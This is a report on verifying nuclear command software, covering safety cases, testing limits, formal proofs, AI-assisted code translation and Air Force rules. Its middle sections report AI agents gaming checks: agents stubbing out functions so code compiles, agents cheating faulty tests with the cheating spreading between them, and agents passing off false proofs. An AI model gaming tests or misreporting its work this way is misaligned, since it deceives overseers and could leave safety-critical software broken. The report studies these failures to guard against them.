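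The Ministry of Defence's *Defence Code of Practice (DCOP) 109 Software and Programmable Hardware* (2026) explains how to apply 00-055 to munitions in general. Suppliers must define the software's safety requirements, preserve the intent of those requirements when breaking them down, and demonstrate that the software meets them. They must also find and mitigate hazardous behavior, address the effects of software that adapts, and provide more confidence where the risk is greater. A body independent of the designer then evaluates the claims, arguments and evidence.

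The British approach can accommodate an unusual design more easily than a list of criteria can, but it depends heavily on how well the contractor argues and how hard the reviewers challenge the argument.

### When a safety case confirms what its authors hoped

On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after leaking fuel touched a hot pipe. All 14 people aboard died. The aircraft's recently completed safety case had missed the danger.

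Charles Haddon-Cave led the official review, published in 2009. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes its verdict that the safety case was "a lamentable job from start to finish". Those involved had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The review concluded that a careful safety case would have prevented the loss.

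Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, told a nuclear industry audience what went wrong with the Nimrod safety case. The ministry had outsourced the work to the aircraft's manufacturers, and nobody at the base that flew and maintained the aircraft took part. The safety case left 40 percent of the risks open or poorly mitigated, including the fatal one. He said that military safety cases in general tended to be written to show that a system was safe rather than to find what might make it unsafe, and that auditors checked the process more than the substance. He still considered safety cases invaluable, but wanted them shorter, written in-house with the help of operators, and renamed "risk cases".

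Nancy Leveson, a software safety researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, doubts that better management is enough. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she argues that asking people to show that a system is safe encourages confirmation bias, leading them to look for supporting evidence and explain away the rest. She would rather have analysts try to show that the system is unsafe. She also found little empirical evidence that safety cases work better than other forms of regulation.

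Defenders have responded by making the search for contrary evidence part of the safety case. *Eliminative Argumentation* (Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, 2015) proposes that confidence in a case should grow only as its writers identify and eliminate defeaters, which are reasons the argument might fail. A defeater can challenge any part of the case. If tests support the claim that the invented launch computer always checks the code, one defeater would be a run in which it launched without a code. Another would be a difference between the test computer and the real one, which would cast doubt on the evidence. A third would be that every wrong code in the tests had the right length, so the results would not justify a claim about all wrong codes.

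This is an improvement, but it does not fully answer Leveson's criticism, because people who want a particular result also choose which doubts to list. An outsider with no stake in the result is a better source of doubts. The Air Force's Cross-Check Analysis team is such an outsider, but it has no published safety argument to challenge. The British system requires such an argument, but its rules are less specific about how independent the challengers must be. A safety case that the Air Force's team had tried to refute would probably be stronger than what either system now provides.

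### How much can testing show?

Suppose a program passes *n* trials without failing, and that each trial is independent and represents real use. If the true probability of failure per trial is *p*, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance drops to 5 percent:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05) / *n* ≈ 3 / *n*.

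Any larger value of *p* would make the clean record too unlikely to believe.

| Upper bound on failure probability | Failure-free trials needed | Time at one trial a minute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | About 2 days |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | Nearly 6 years |
| 1 in 1 trillion | 3 trillion | Nearly 6 million years |

A thousand test computers could run the three million trials in about two days, so a bound of one in a million is feasible for a program that runs quickly, but a bound of one in a trillion is not. If a trial fails and a programmer repairs the fault, the count strictly speaking starts again from zero.

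The two assumptions are often harder to satisfy than the required number of trials. The trials should include each condition as often as it occurs in real use, but launch control software matters most in conditions that have never occurred. Trials may not be independent if the program retains data from one to the next. The calculation also does not cover deliberate sabotage.

The same arithmetic applies to years of safe operation. As a rough illustration, 450 Minuteman III missiles on alert for 55 years would amount to about 25,000 missile-years, with no inadvertent launch on record. That puts the upper bound on the launch rate at about one in 8,000 missile-years. The Air Force's limit for an inadvertent programmed launch is one in a trillion per missile, so this record falls short of showing that the limit is met by a factor of more than 100 million. The Nimrod's 30 years of flying were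 also weak evidence about the risk of a rare fire, and weaker still because the aircraft had aged and its use had changed.

Butler and Finelli (1993), two NASA researchers, worked through this problem for aircraft in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. A typical target in civil aviation is a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. By the calculation above, showing that software meets this target would take three billion hours of failure-free testing, or about 340 years on a thousand computers. Butler and Finelli also considered models that extrapolate from how failures become rarer as programmers fix bugs, and found that these still required excessive testing.

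They conclude that a program might be that reliable, and a very small one might even be perfect, but that testing could not show it. At these levels, confidence has to come from reasoning about the design.

### The numerical criteria for weapons

Governments set numerical limits on the risk of accidental nuclear detonation, some of them far below what testing could demonstrate. The Department of Defense's *The DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Elements* (1996) distinguished the four qualitative surety standards from the quantitative design criteria issued separately for each weapon. The best-known US figures come from a 1968 letter by Carl Walske, a senior Defense Department official for atomic energy. The British figures are in the guidance that the Defence Nuclear Safety Regulator (2021) issued alongside its regulations.

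| Criterion | Limit or target |
|---|---|
| US: accidental detonation in normal conditions | 1 in 1 billion per weapon over its lifetime |
| US: accidental detonation in abnormal conditions, such as a fire | 1 in 1 million per accident or exposure |
| US and UK: nuclear yield if the high explosive detonates at any one point | 1 in 1 million |
| UK: unintended nuclear yield | 1 in 100 million per year, for all warheads in one phase of their life cycle |

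The US threshold for a nuclear yield is the energy of four pounds of TNT, and the British threshold is nearly the same, at two kilograms (about 4.4 pounds).

None of these is a software criterion. The first two US limits cover malfunctions inside the warhead when it has received no arming signals. If faulty software sent valid arming signals, the warhead would arm as designed, and the limits would not cover the failure. Safety engineers can support such small numbers mainly because warhead safety relies on parts whose physical behavior has no equivalent in software, such as switches that stay open without a unique signal and components that fail harmlessly in a fire before the switches do. They can test these parts separately and combine the results.

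The British regulator's target is a guide and is not mandatory. The regulator considers it impracticable to show convincingly with numbers that the risk is below one in 100 million per year, so it asks for evidence that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable.

To prevent an unintended yield, the guidance calls for at least three independent lines of defense, each failing less than once in a thousand demands. If the lines fail independently, all three fail together less than once in a billion demands. Test evidence for one line requires about 3,000 trials without a failure, which is achievable for many devices. Where tests cannot provide statistically significant evidence, the regulator may accept sound engineering judgment instead.

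The regulator therefore counts two lines as separate only if the assessors can show that a shared cause of failure is at least "unlikely", meaning one in a thousand, and ideally "very unlikely", meaning one in a million. Read literally, the lower standard would allow a pair that is no better than a single line, because a shared cause could defeat both once in a thousand demands. Only the one-in-a-million standard matches the result of multiplying the two lines' failure probabilities.

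### Do independently written programs fail independently?

Engineers have long hoped to make software more reliable by having separate teams write versions of the same program and choosing the output by vote. As with the warning sensors, the probabilities of failure multiply only if the failures are independent.

Knight and Leveson (1986) tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program from one specification. The program used simulated radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor against an incoming missile. Each version had to pass 200 acceptance tests, and the researchers then ran each one on a million more cases.

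The programs were individually good, and six never failed. But two or more versions failed together in 1,255 of the million cases, when about 126 would have been expected if failures were independent. In the worst cases, eight versions failed at once. The students tended to make mistakes in the same difficult parts of the problem, even though they had not copied one another. Sometimes they made different errors that the same input exposed.

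The experiment showed that separate authorship does not justify multiplying the programs' failure probabilities as if they failed independently. Students working from a single specification may not represent professional teams, and one experiment cannot show how strongly failures are linked elsewhere. Voting is still useful because it corrects any error that only a minority of the programs make. Butler and Finelli added that testing cannot establish independence at very high reliability, because measuring how often two programs fail together takes as many trials as measuring the reliability of the combined system directly.

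Even an independent Cross-Check Analysis team will probably share some of the developer's blind spots, particularly since both start from the same plan.

### What formal proof adds

A formal proof can cover every possible input, which testing almost never can. Engineers write a mathematical description of what the program must do, called a specification, and another of how its code behaves. They then prove that the code always meets the specification, and a computer checks each step of the proof.

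The best-known example of formal verification is seL4, an operating system kernel, which controls what every other program may do. *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (Klein et al., 2009) reports a proof that about 8,700 lines of C matched their specification. Earlier testing had found 16 defects in the code, and the verification found another 144. The proof took about 20 person-years, including the time spent developing reusable methods and tools.

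The original proof assumed that the compiler, the processor, the start-up code and a small amount of assembly language were correct. *Translation Validation for a Verified OS Kernel* (Sewell, Myreen and Klein, 2013) later removed the need to assume the compiler was correct, by proving that the compiled machine code matched the C code. Other proofs showed that the kernel enforces limits on which programs can change or read one another's data.

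The kernel's proofs still depend on assumptions about the hardware. In 2018, researchers disclosed Meltdown and Spectre, processor flaws that let programs infer secret data from small differences in timing. The proofs did not model timing, so they remained mathematically valid but did not rule out this kind of leak.

The High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems program (HACMS), run by the US defense research agency DARPA, tried these methods on whole vehicles. *The HACMS Program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes the results. At the start, professional attackers could take over a small commercial drone. Engineers then rebuilt its software with verified components and safer programming languages. The attackers had six weeks and the full source code, and found no way to break in remotely. In a later test on an unmanned Boeing helicopter, the attackers began with control of one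 non-critical part of the software. They could crash that part but could not get out of it to disturb the flight.

A failed attack provides a different kind of evidence from a proof because it also tests the assumptions a proof relies on. However, another team, or the same team with six more weeks, might have succeeded.

In the safety case for the invented launch computer, seL4 would strongly support the claim that no other program can alter the launch function's memory, but it would add little support for the other claims. A perfectly isolated program can still send a launch signal without checking the code if it was written that way. Engineers would have to specify and prove the launch logic separately, which might be practical if that logic were small.

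Proofs could also rest on a wrong specification. If the specification required one crew command and the weapon system needed two, the proof would still succeed. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca et al., 2017) found 16 bugs in three verified systems. The bugs came from mistaken assumptions in specifications, in verification tools, and about the unverified software around the verified part. None was in the communication protocols at the core of the proofs. A safety case should therefore list a proof's assumptions as claims that need their own evidence.

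The other obstacle is the amount of work that proofs take. Re-proving seL4 after small local changes required fairly little effort, but Klein and colleagues estimated that one large feature affecting many parts of the kernel took one and a half to two person-years. A later DARPA program, PROVERS, aims to let ordinary engineers create proofs and keep them current as the code changes. AI tools that write proofs may reduce the work further, though somebody still has to get the specification right.

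### Proving that an old and a new program behave alike

If a programmer has restructured certified code, it may be enough to prove that the new version always gives the same outputs as the old one. The old program then serves as the specification, so nobody has to write out everything the program should do.

A typical tool represents both programs as formulas and uses a solver to search for an input that, when given to both, makes their outputs differ. If the solver finds one, the programmer gets an exact counterexample. If it proves that none exists, the programs are equivalent as far as the formulas describe them. In *Regression Verification*, Godlin and Strichman (2009) showed how to do this one function at a time, so that the effort depends more on the size of the change than on the size of the program.

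No method can settle the question for every pair of programs, but the Air Force's coding rules keep programs simple enough to be good candidates.

The tool's result can depend on how its formulas represent the inputs. In the earlier example of a bouncing switch, the old program reads the switch twice and the new one reads it once. If the tool represents the switch as a single fixed value, the two readings always agree, so it reports that the programs are equivalent. If it represents each reading separately, it quickly finds the case in which the first is "on" and the second is "off", where the old program refuses consent and the new one accepts it. The second model is correct because a switch can change between readings.

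An ordinary equivalence proof has other limits:

- It preserves the old program's mistakes.
- It covers outputs but not usually timing, so an engineer would still have to recheck the deadlines.
- A proof about source code does not cover the compiler. The engineer can compare the two machine-code programs instead, or use a compiler that has its own proof.

CompCert, a C compiler, has a formal proof of correctness for most of its stages. When Yang and colleagues tested C compilers with random programs, they found errors in CompCert too, but only in parts that the proof did not cover. In about six years of processor time, their tests found no case where the verified stages produced wrong code.

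The Air Force already accepts the principle for hardware. It requires independent checkers to show that a custom-built chip is logically equivalent to its source code. It could reasonably treat a similar proof for restructured software as grounds for a narrower Cross-Check Analysis, provided the independent team ran the proof tool themselves and examined how it represented switches, interrupts and other outside inputs. The team would still need to check timing, memory separation and the final build, but would not have to analyze every path through the logic again.

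## What can AI tools do with code of this kind, and how do they fail?

AI tools can now rewrite programs of more than half a million lines in days or weeks, and most of the code they produce behaves like the original. The available tests often miss the remaining errors. Almost all of the evidence for this comes from ordinary software.

The tools are large language models, which are neural networks trained on huge amounts of text and source code. An AI agent is a language model set up to work through a task by itself, for example by editing files and running tests.

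### AI around nuclear weapon systems

The clearest public case involves maintenance records. In August 2026 the Air Force was looking for an AI agent to bring together design drawings, maintenance records and other data on the Minuteman III missile in one interface, according to TechRadar's *Why the US Air Force wants AI*. The data sit in about 60 disconnected systems, from local hard drives to shared networks. The first phase covers only controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret. Earlier attempts to centralize the data failed, for reasons not given in the article.

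Investigators of the 2010 outage that cut off 50 missiles found that the Air Force had never adopted some of the recommendations made after the same fault in 1998. A good search tool of this kind might have reminded someone of them. But a tool that left out a step or invented one could mislead a technician, so crews would still need to check its answers against the original documents.

The notice describes no role for AI in launching or operating the missiles. There appears to be no public case of an AI tool changing certified nuclear code, but this is weak evidence that it has never happened, since nobody would have to announce it.

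### Two large rewrites in 2026

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript code outside a web browser. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, used AI agents to translate it from the programming language Zig to Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) gives an unusually detailed account of the work, including what went wrong. GitHub, which hosts software projects, used agents to rewrite the software that runs its AI assistant, Copilot.

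| | Bun | GitHub Copilot runtime |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 535,496 lines of Zig | TypeScript |
| Result | About 780,000 lines of Rust | More than 800,000 lines of Rust |
| Time | 11 days | About 14.5 weeks |
| Cost of AI use | About $165,000 | About $120,000 |
| Supervision | One engineer, with AI agents as reviewers | One lead engineer; colleagues reviewed the work |
| Method | Everything at once, checked with the existing tests | In stages, with automated tests and continued releases |

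Sumner first had the agents write a guide to translating each Zig pattern into Rust, then tried it on three files before moving on to all 1,448. Up to about 64 agents worked at once. For each piece of work, one agent wrote the code and at least two others looked for faults in it. The reviewers saw only the change, not the first agent's reasoning. Sumner monitored the process, read much of the code and changed the agents' instructions when they went wrong.

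Bun's tests were written in TypeScript and did not depend on Bun's own language, so they worked for both versions. On one Linux system they made nearly 1.4 million checks. Sumner merged the new code only after every test passed on all six platforms, and confirmed by hand that the tests were really running.

When Sumner asked the agents to make the code compile, some replaced the functions that caused errors with empty stand-ins. The code then compiled, but those functions no longer did anything. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject code that needed a long comment to justify a workaround, and the problem stopped within hours.

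The new version still had 19 known faults that the old version did not have, and Sumner's team has fixed them all. Most came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. In one case, a line of Zig checked a condition and also added a file to a list. The equivalent check in Rust exists only in debug builds, which programmers use to look for errors. The compiler removed the whole line from the version for users, so the program no longer added the file.

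The same mistake would be serious in the invented aircraft's switch reader, which has to erase the prearm message after sending it. If a translator put the erasure inside a check of this kind, the debug build would erase the message but the installed build would leave it in memory. Tests would catch this only if they ran on the installed build and checked the memory after the message was sent.

Sumner is an interested party, as an employee of Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude, the model that did the rewrite. Willison (2026) provides outside support for some of the account, having inspected a copy of Anthropic's coding tool and found signs that it already contained the new version of Bun. Sumner also reports that the rewrite fixes 128 bugs present in the last Zig version.

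GitHub's rewrite was slower but exposed less new code at a time. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that the team split it into 128 pull requests (proposed changes that colleagues review before accepting), averaging more than 6,000 lines each. *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (Jovanović, 2026) points out that nobody read all 800,000 lines. By late August, GitHub was telling users that its command-line tool ran on the new code. In *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (2026), Toub, the engineer who led the work, says that a rewrite this size was not affordable before AI agents.

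Some software engineers doubt that old systems can be modernized this quickly. Van Deursen's *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer* calls it "dangerously naive" to think that a few engineers with AI could modernize a program of several million lines in months. The two rewrites show that speed is no longer the main obstacle for programs somewhat smaller than that. But the developers of both rewrites understood the old code, had plenty of tests and could repair a mistake with an update. The owners of an old system may have none of these advantages.

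Routine cleanup resembles refactoring more than a complete rewrite does. In May 2025, Microsoft began using a Copilot agent on the core of .NET, its platform for running programs. According to daily.dev's summary of ten months of results, the team accepted 535 of the agent's 878 pull requests. Cleanup and removal of old code had the highest acceptance rate, at 84.7 percent, and performance improvements had the lowest, at 54.5 percent. Acceptance by the team is weaker evidence than a test showing that the program behaves as before.

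### How often does translated code behave like the original?

DARPA's TRACTOR program aims to automate the translation of C into Rust. When DARPA (2024) announced the program, it explained that the Defense Department has many long-lived systems, which depend disproportionately on languages like C. Six teams began work in June 2025, according to a keynote by Wallach (2026). Barrett-Wilt (2025) reported in *Translating Legacy Code for a Safer Future* that one team, from four universities, has a $5 million award to build tools that translate code "safely and verifiably". MIT Lincoln Laboratory evaluates the results.

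DARPA's *Translating All C to Rust* aims for the quality and style of a skilled Rust programmer. That is sensible for code that people will maintain for decades, but it conflicts with keeping the translation close to the original, which matters for certified software. Sumner had the agents produce Rust that followed the old Zig closely, so that anyone who knew the old code could understand the new. A close translation could also let a verification team reuse more of its requirement traces, but it invites errors like the vanishing line, where similar code means different things in the two languages.

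*Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C* (Hassnain, 2026) is the best recent measurement of translation quality. It surveys 34 systems that use language models to translate C into Rust. Eleven had released both the original programs and the translations in runnable form. Hassnain ran both versions on the same generated inputs and compared every output, ignoring differences on inputs for which C does not define what the program should do.

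All eleven systems had released defective translations. Hassnain found 160 defects, of which 93 were wrong outputs or crashes on ordinary inputs. The rates varied widely. These are the results for the five systems with the most comparable samples:

| System | Translations tested | No defect found | Defective translations that the system's own check had accepted | Planted errors that the re-test caught |
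|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLOURINE | 286 | 98% | 0 of 6 | 88% (some functions only) |
| AdaTrans | 100 | 91% | 1 of 9 | At least 75% |
| SACTOR | 34 | 85% | 5 of 5 | At most 63% |
| VERT | 305 | 84% | 48 of 48 | At least 60% to 78%, by type of function |
| ACTOR | 149 | 76% | 26 of 36 | At least 42% |

The last column shows how many planted errors the re-test caught. Hassnain planted them one at a time in translations that had agreed with the C code, to check whether the test could detect mistakes. A clean result for an ACTOR translation is therefore weaker evidence than one for a simple function from FLOURINE, and the true share of correct translations is probably lower than the table suggests.

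ACTOR is the most relevant to defense because it translates a set of test programs from DARPA. About half of the defects in its translations involved reading numbers. For example, the C programs accepted a number with a leading space, but the Rust versions rejected it. Many users would never notice this difference, but it could cause a program to reject valid messages if they arrive in an old format from equipment that nobody can change.

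Several of the systems behind these figures date from 2024, and newer models may do better. Hassnain used an AI assistant to group the differences into defects, so the exact total could shift a little. However, an author checked a sample of 12 without seeing the assistant's labels and agreed about the cause of all nine defects in it. Every counted defect also comes with an input that anyone can use to reproduce it.

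### How a wrong translation passes its tests

The systems' own checks had accepted 86 defective translations. For 81 of these, the released check had never compared the two programs on an input that would reveal the defect.

One of VERT's translations shows how this happens. The C program calculates the *n*th hexagonal number with the formula *n*(2*n* − 1). The Rust program sums a series that equals *n*<sup>2</sup>. For *n* = 3, the C program returns 15 and the Rust program returns 9. According to VERT's records, the translation passed two checks. One of them used a model checker, a tool that can prove a statement about every input in a chosen range.

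The model checker was supposed to compare the programs for *n* = 0 and *n* = 1. But a setup error stopped it from reaching the comparison, so it would have reported success whatever the Rust program calculated. Even a working comparison would have missed this defect, since both formulas give 0 for *n* = 0 and 1 for *n* = 1. A reviewer who saw only "model checking: passed" would have had no reason to suspect either problem. Hassnain found that none of the 90 recorded passes of this kind had reached the comparison.

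Other checks ran but covered too little. In one of SACTOR's translations, a card game program treated every card as present. The test printed a failure message but exited with the code for success, and the check read only that code. His2Trans replaced a library's original tests with 14 new ones, none of which called a function that copies a specified amount of text. The translated function ignores that amount and fails the library's original test for it.

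FLOURINE had a different problem. One of its functions should combine four bytes into a single 32-bit number by placing each byte in its own position. The translation added the bytes together instead, so it returned 337 rather than 775,475,992. FLOURINE's own check had rejected this translation, but the developers released it as a success. They did the same with 19 other rejected files, though most of those turned out to have no detectable defect. The mistake was in configuration control, because nobody had made sure that the released file was the one that passed, and better testing would not have prevented it. The Air Force's bit-for-bit comparison is meant to catch this kind of mistake.

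AI-written tests can also make a faulty program look correct. An agent that writes tests by observing what the program does may record a fault as the expected result, and later versions then have to reproduce the fault to pass. About two-thirds of the lines the .NET team's agent added were tests, and the team warned that some might encode incorrect behavior.

Hassnain recommends a fairly clear but laborious remedy: comparing every output on inputs that the translator never saw, confirming that a proof tool reaches the statement it is supposed to prove, and testing the check itself with translations known to be wrong. The last of these was reported for only one of the 34 systems. Where a check compared the full outputs, it worked well. All the ACTOR defects that its recorded inputs could expose were in translations that ACTOR had already rejected.

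### Agents that cheat on tests

More worryingly, an agent may knowingly break the rules to pass a test. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The agent could submit correct code anyway or report the faulty test. The instructions prohibited writing code specifically to pass the faulty test, and Vaid counted doing so as cheating.

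Agents working alone seldom cheated. In the first experiment, with one OpenAI model, 7 percent did. Vaid then put agents into teams that shared a record of submitted work, and the behavior spread:

- When the record showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94 percent of the agents who saw it cheated. With only honest work in the record, 4 percent did.
- An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats. Even so, 34 percent of the agents who then saw a cheat in the record cheated themselves.
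- In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, against 2 percent of the others.

Small changes in wording had large effects on cheating. When single agents were told that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and were not told this. Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but the number fell to 12 after one warning and to 2 after a second.

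The choice of model mattered even more. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and when it could see a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid notes that another study found an earlier Claude model copying cheats more often than an OpenAI model, so a good result for one model in one setting may not hold for related models.

These rates do not predict how often agents cheat in everyday work, because Vaid made it impossible to pass honestly and planted the first cheat in most experiments. But old software can also make a test impossible to pass honestly. Suppose a test for the switch reader expects a response after exactly 40 milliseconds, because that is how long an obsolete processor took. A correct program on a new processor would fail. A good engineer would question the test, but an agent told to make every test pass might add a useless delay.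 Sumner's agents did something similar with the empty functions, though they were asked only to make the code compile.

The experiments also show that rejecting bad code may not be enough, because other agents may copy it if they can still read it. A developer could reduce this risk by giving agents separate workspaces and keeping rejected code out of the shared record. A person or a compromised tool could also insert a fault deliberately. The assumption of malice in a Nuclear Safety Cross-Check Analysis (NSCCA) applies to that case, whoever or whatever wrote the code.

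### Do AI reviewers make the same mistakes?

Like warning sensors, agents that check one another work best if they fail independently. There is good reason to expect AI reviewers to share mistakes. Bun's reviewing agents were copies of the model that wrote the code, so they had learned the same things. Hiding the writer's reasoning from them was sensible because it kept them from simply accepting a bad argument, but it could not give them knowledge the model lacked. The reviewers caught serious errors in memory handling before Sumner merged the code, but they and the tests both missed the 19 regressions.

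Models from different companies are probably better checks on one another, but they also learn from much of the same public code. The experiment with 27 student programs showed that even programs written separately by different people tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. Hassnain's results cannot show how strong this effect is between translators, because each one translated different programs. Vaid measured a strong dependence among agents in cheating, which may spread differently from honest error.

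A program office therefore should not multiply the error rates of two AI reviewers as if their errors were independent. It would gain more from a different kind of second check, such as running the old and new programs side by side. In Hassnain's re-test, ordinary scripts generated nearly all the inputs, and no language model helped choose them. The re-test found defects that the translators' own checks had missed.

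### What AI could add to the evidence

AI could be more useful for checking old code than for rewriting it. A tool that only reads code and flags possible problems does not change the certified program, so an incorrect flag wastes some of an engineer's time but cannot affect a weapon.

**Finding faults.** After the rewrite, Sumner's team set up continuous fuzzing for the parts of Bun that interpret files. When the fuzzer finds a fault, an agent reproduces it and proposes a repair for a person to review. By July 2026 the fuzzer had run those parts 100 billion times, leading to about 15 proposed repairs. The same division of labor would suit a verification team, although the team would have to keep its findings from the developer.

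**Recovering specifications.** The people who wrote an old program may have left without recording why it works as it does. An AI tool can read the code and draft a description for engineers to correct. Several new projects also use written descriptions to guide translation. *SpeC2Rust* (2026) does this for C and *Req2Rust* (2026) for C++, while *Beyond Source Code* (2026) evaluates specifications in ordinary language. Code shows what a program does, but not always what its authors wanted. A model might call the switch reader's second reading of the switch redundant, or correctly guess that it guards against electrical bounce. An engineer who knows the hardware would have to judge whether the description is right.

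**Comparing old and new programs.** Arvinte and Cornelius of Intel are working on ways to test at scale whether translated programs are equivalent to the originals (*IDEAS for TRACTOR*, 2026). AI can write the surrounding test software, as it did for part of Hassnain's study.

Writing machine-checked proofs is the most promising use of AI tools, because a proof checker applies the same rules whether a person or an AI wrote the proof. Nobody has to trust the AI if the checker is sound and the statement being proved is the right one.

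Results on real programs are still narrower than this promise. Hassnain's survey includes Heimdall, which translates small C programs that run inside an operating system's kernel. Heimdall compares the original and the translation symbolically, reasoning about whole classes of inputs at once instead of running examples. It is also the only system in the survey whose developers tested their check on wrong translations. That makes it a better model for weapon software than the large rewrites, though Hassnain could not re-test it because its programs do not run as ordinary applications.

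VERT's unreachable comparisons show that a formal tool can report success without having proved anything useful. AI agents may exploit such gaps. In a Google DeepMind experiment, agents passed off false mathematical proofs that an automatic checker accepted, and the practice spread through a shared library, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*. The same agents had already produced 37 genuine proofs, and about 24 percent of the agents tried to expose the false proofs, tbreak reports. To guard against this, a verification team could write and lock the statement to be proved, then run the finished proof through a separate checker that the agents had never been able to access.

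### Which results apply to old weapon software?

Old weapon software lacks almost everything that made Bun a good candidate, although some of its differences from Bun favor AI. It may be small, tied to one processor and written in a language or style with few public examples.

If a program were as small as the early Minuteman III flight program, a team could read every line of the translation, which nobody did for GitHub's 800,000 lines, and a complete proof would be more realistic. But there would also be much less reason to use AI for the rewriting. In the earlier invented refactoring example, an agent that did the programming in a day would still leave ten months of verification. The .NET team found, on a smaller scale, that reviewing code had replaced writing it as the bottleneck.

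The published success rates probably overstate how well these tools would do on such code. Hassnain's sample includes standard utilities, a well-known compression program and solutions to popular programming exercises. Code like this is much more common in models' training data than code resembling a 1970s missile program. Nearly all the new translation work also targets Rust, whereas the Air Force recommends Ada, C and C++ for new software. Good results in Rust are encouraging for Ada, since both languages catch many memory errors, but there are far fewer public Ada programs on which to train a model.

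Hardware is a bigger problem. Hassnain's re-test compared outputs, so it would not reveal a translated program that gave the right answer too late. It also covered only programs that run as ordinary applications, without direct control of switches, clocks or radio equipment. To repeat the test for the switch reader, engineers would need the original processor or an accurate emulator. An unvalidated simulator could produce the same false agreement that concerned the reviewers of the early Minuteman software.

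Hassnain's rule of ignoring differences on inputs for which C defines no behavior also needs changing. The rule is fair in that the translator has no way to determine which result is correct. But an old weapon program has run for decades with one compiler on one processor, and its operators may unknowingly rely on what that combination does. For certified software, the compiled program is therefore a better standard of comparison than its source code.

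The findings about weak checks apply most directly to nuclear command software. Inputs were on record for 109 of the defects in accepted translations, and 105 of those defects appeared only on inputs that the check had never run. In nuclear command software, the most important inputs are also the rarest, such as a withdrawn consent during a processor fault or a damaged message just before release. A test suite built from routine operation would contain few of them, so a translation could pass every test and still be wrong in the cases for which the software was certified.

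## What rules govern AI-assisted changes to this software?

No public US rule appears to deal specifically with AI-assisted changes to nuclear command software, which include any edit to the software, its tests or its configuration that an AI model wrote, translated or proposed. A program office that wanted to make such a change would have to combine two sets of rules. The Air Force's software manual, DAFMAN 91-119, covers nuclear weapon systems but never mentions AI. A Pentagon instruction in force since September 2026 covers AI-written code but does not single out nuclear systems. Most laws and international statements about AI and nuclear weapons concern the decision to use a weapon and barely cover software maintenance.

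### An AI-written patch under the Air Force manual

Suppose an engineer asks an AI tool to make the invented aircraft's switch reader wait slightly longer for the contacts to settle. The tool changes twelve lines, including some in the function that builds the prearm message. The conclusions below about this patch are interpretations of the published text, not official rulings. The Safety Center decides which requirements apply, and it does not seem to have ruled publicly on AI tools.

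The patch has to meet the same criteria as handwritten code. The Department of the Air Force applies its requirements to all source code, "even auto-generated code", and expects such code to be intelligible to verifiers and easy to audit. It also applies them, in general, to the output of any technology that automatically translates "a design language to an operational format". The Air Force was probably thinking of tools that turn engineering diagrams into code. It is debatable whether a request typed in English is a design language, but the wording on auto-generated code covers the patch either way. Because the patch edits a function that initiates a Critical Signal, it needs a Nuclear Safety Cross-Check Analysis (NSCCA), the strictest independent check.

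Current models usually write readable code, so a twelve-line patch should pass the intelligibility test. Verifiers can read any explanation the tool supplies, but they must still examine the code itself because the manual does not let them rely on documentation alone.

A model may also reproduce public code from its training data. Developers may use open source software in certified code only if they have fully reviewed its source code. Copied passages would not be labeled, so the practical answer is to review every AI-written line to that standard.

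The requirements for the tool are looser. Tools should be mature, come from a reputable source and suit the task. The Safety Center can disqualify a tool or vendor based on threat information. The manual does not define maturity for tools, although it requires an operating system to have been on sale for five years. Few AI models would meet a similar requirement, because their makers replace them often. A program office might argue that the vendor's product line is mature even if the latest model is new. That interpretation is generous, because two models sold under nearly the same name can make different mistakes.

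Under two other provisions, developers should follow a reproducible process and, when they modify software, keep the versions of their development tools consistent from one release to the next. If an AI model counts as a development tool, a hosted service that changes its model every few weeks would make that consistency hard to maintain. A developer could instead run one saved version of a model on its own computers. The model might still produce a different patch each time it received the same request, but two programmers would also write different patches, and the manual calls for a reproducible process rather than identical code.

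Record-keeping is harder to fix by interpreting the manual's existing rules. The developer, like the NSCCA team, must keep its source code in a system with non-repudiable (undeniable) records of changes. If the AI tool saves its patch through the engineer's account, the record proves which account made the change, but not whether the engineer read it. The manual does not require the record to name the model or preserve the request it was given. A careful developer would give the tool its own identity in the system and have the engineer sign separately after reviewing the patch.

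### Could the developer and the verifiers use the same model?

An independent verification team may not share its methods, plans, configurations or other verification data with the developer. If both organizations use an AI service run by the same company, whether they break this rule depends first on what data the service keeps.

If the company trains its model on the verifiers' requests, or stores them where the developer's agents can search, the verifiers have unintentionally shared their data, which on a plain reading is a breach. If each side has a separate copy of the model that retains nothing, no data passes between the two sides, and the arrangement probably complies with the wording. Under the manual, both sides are even expected to use the same compiler, as long as the verifiers get their copy from its original provider.

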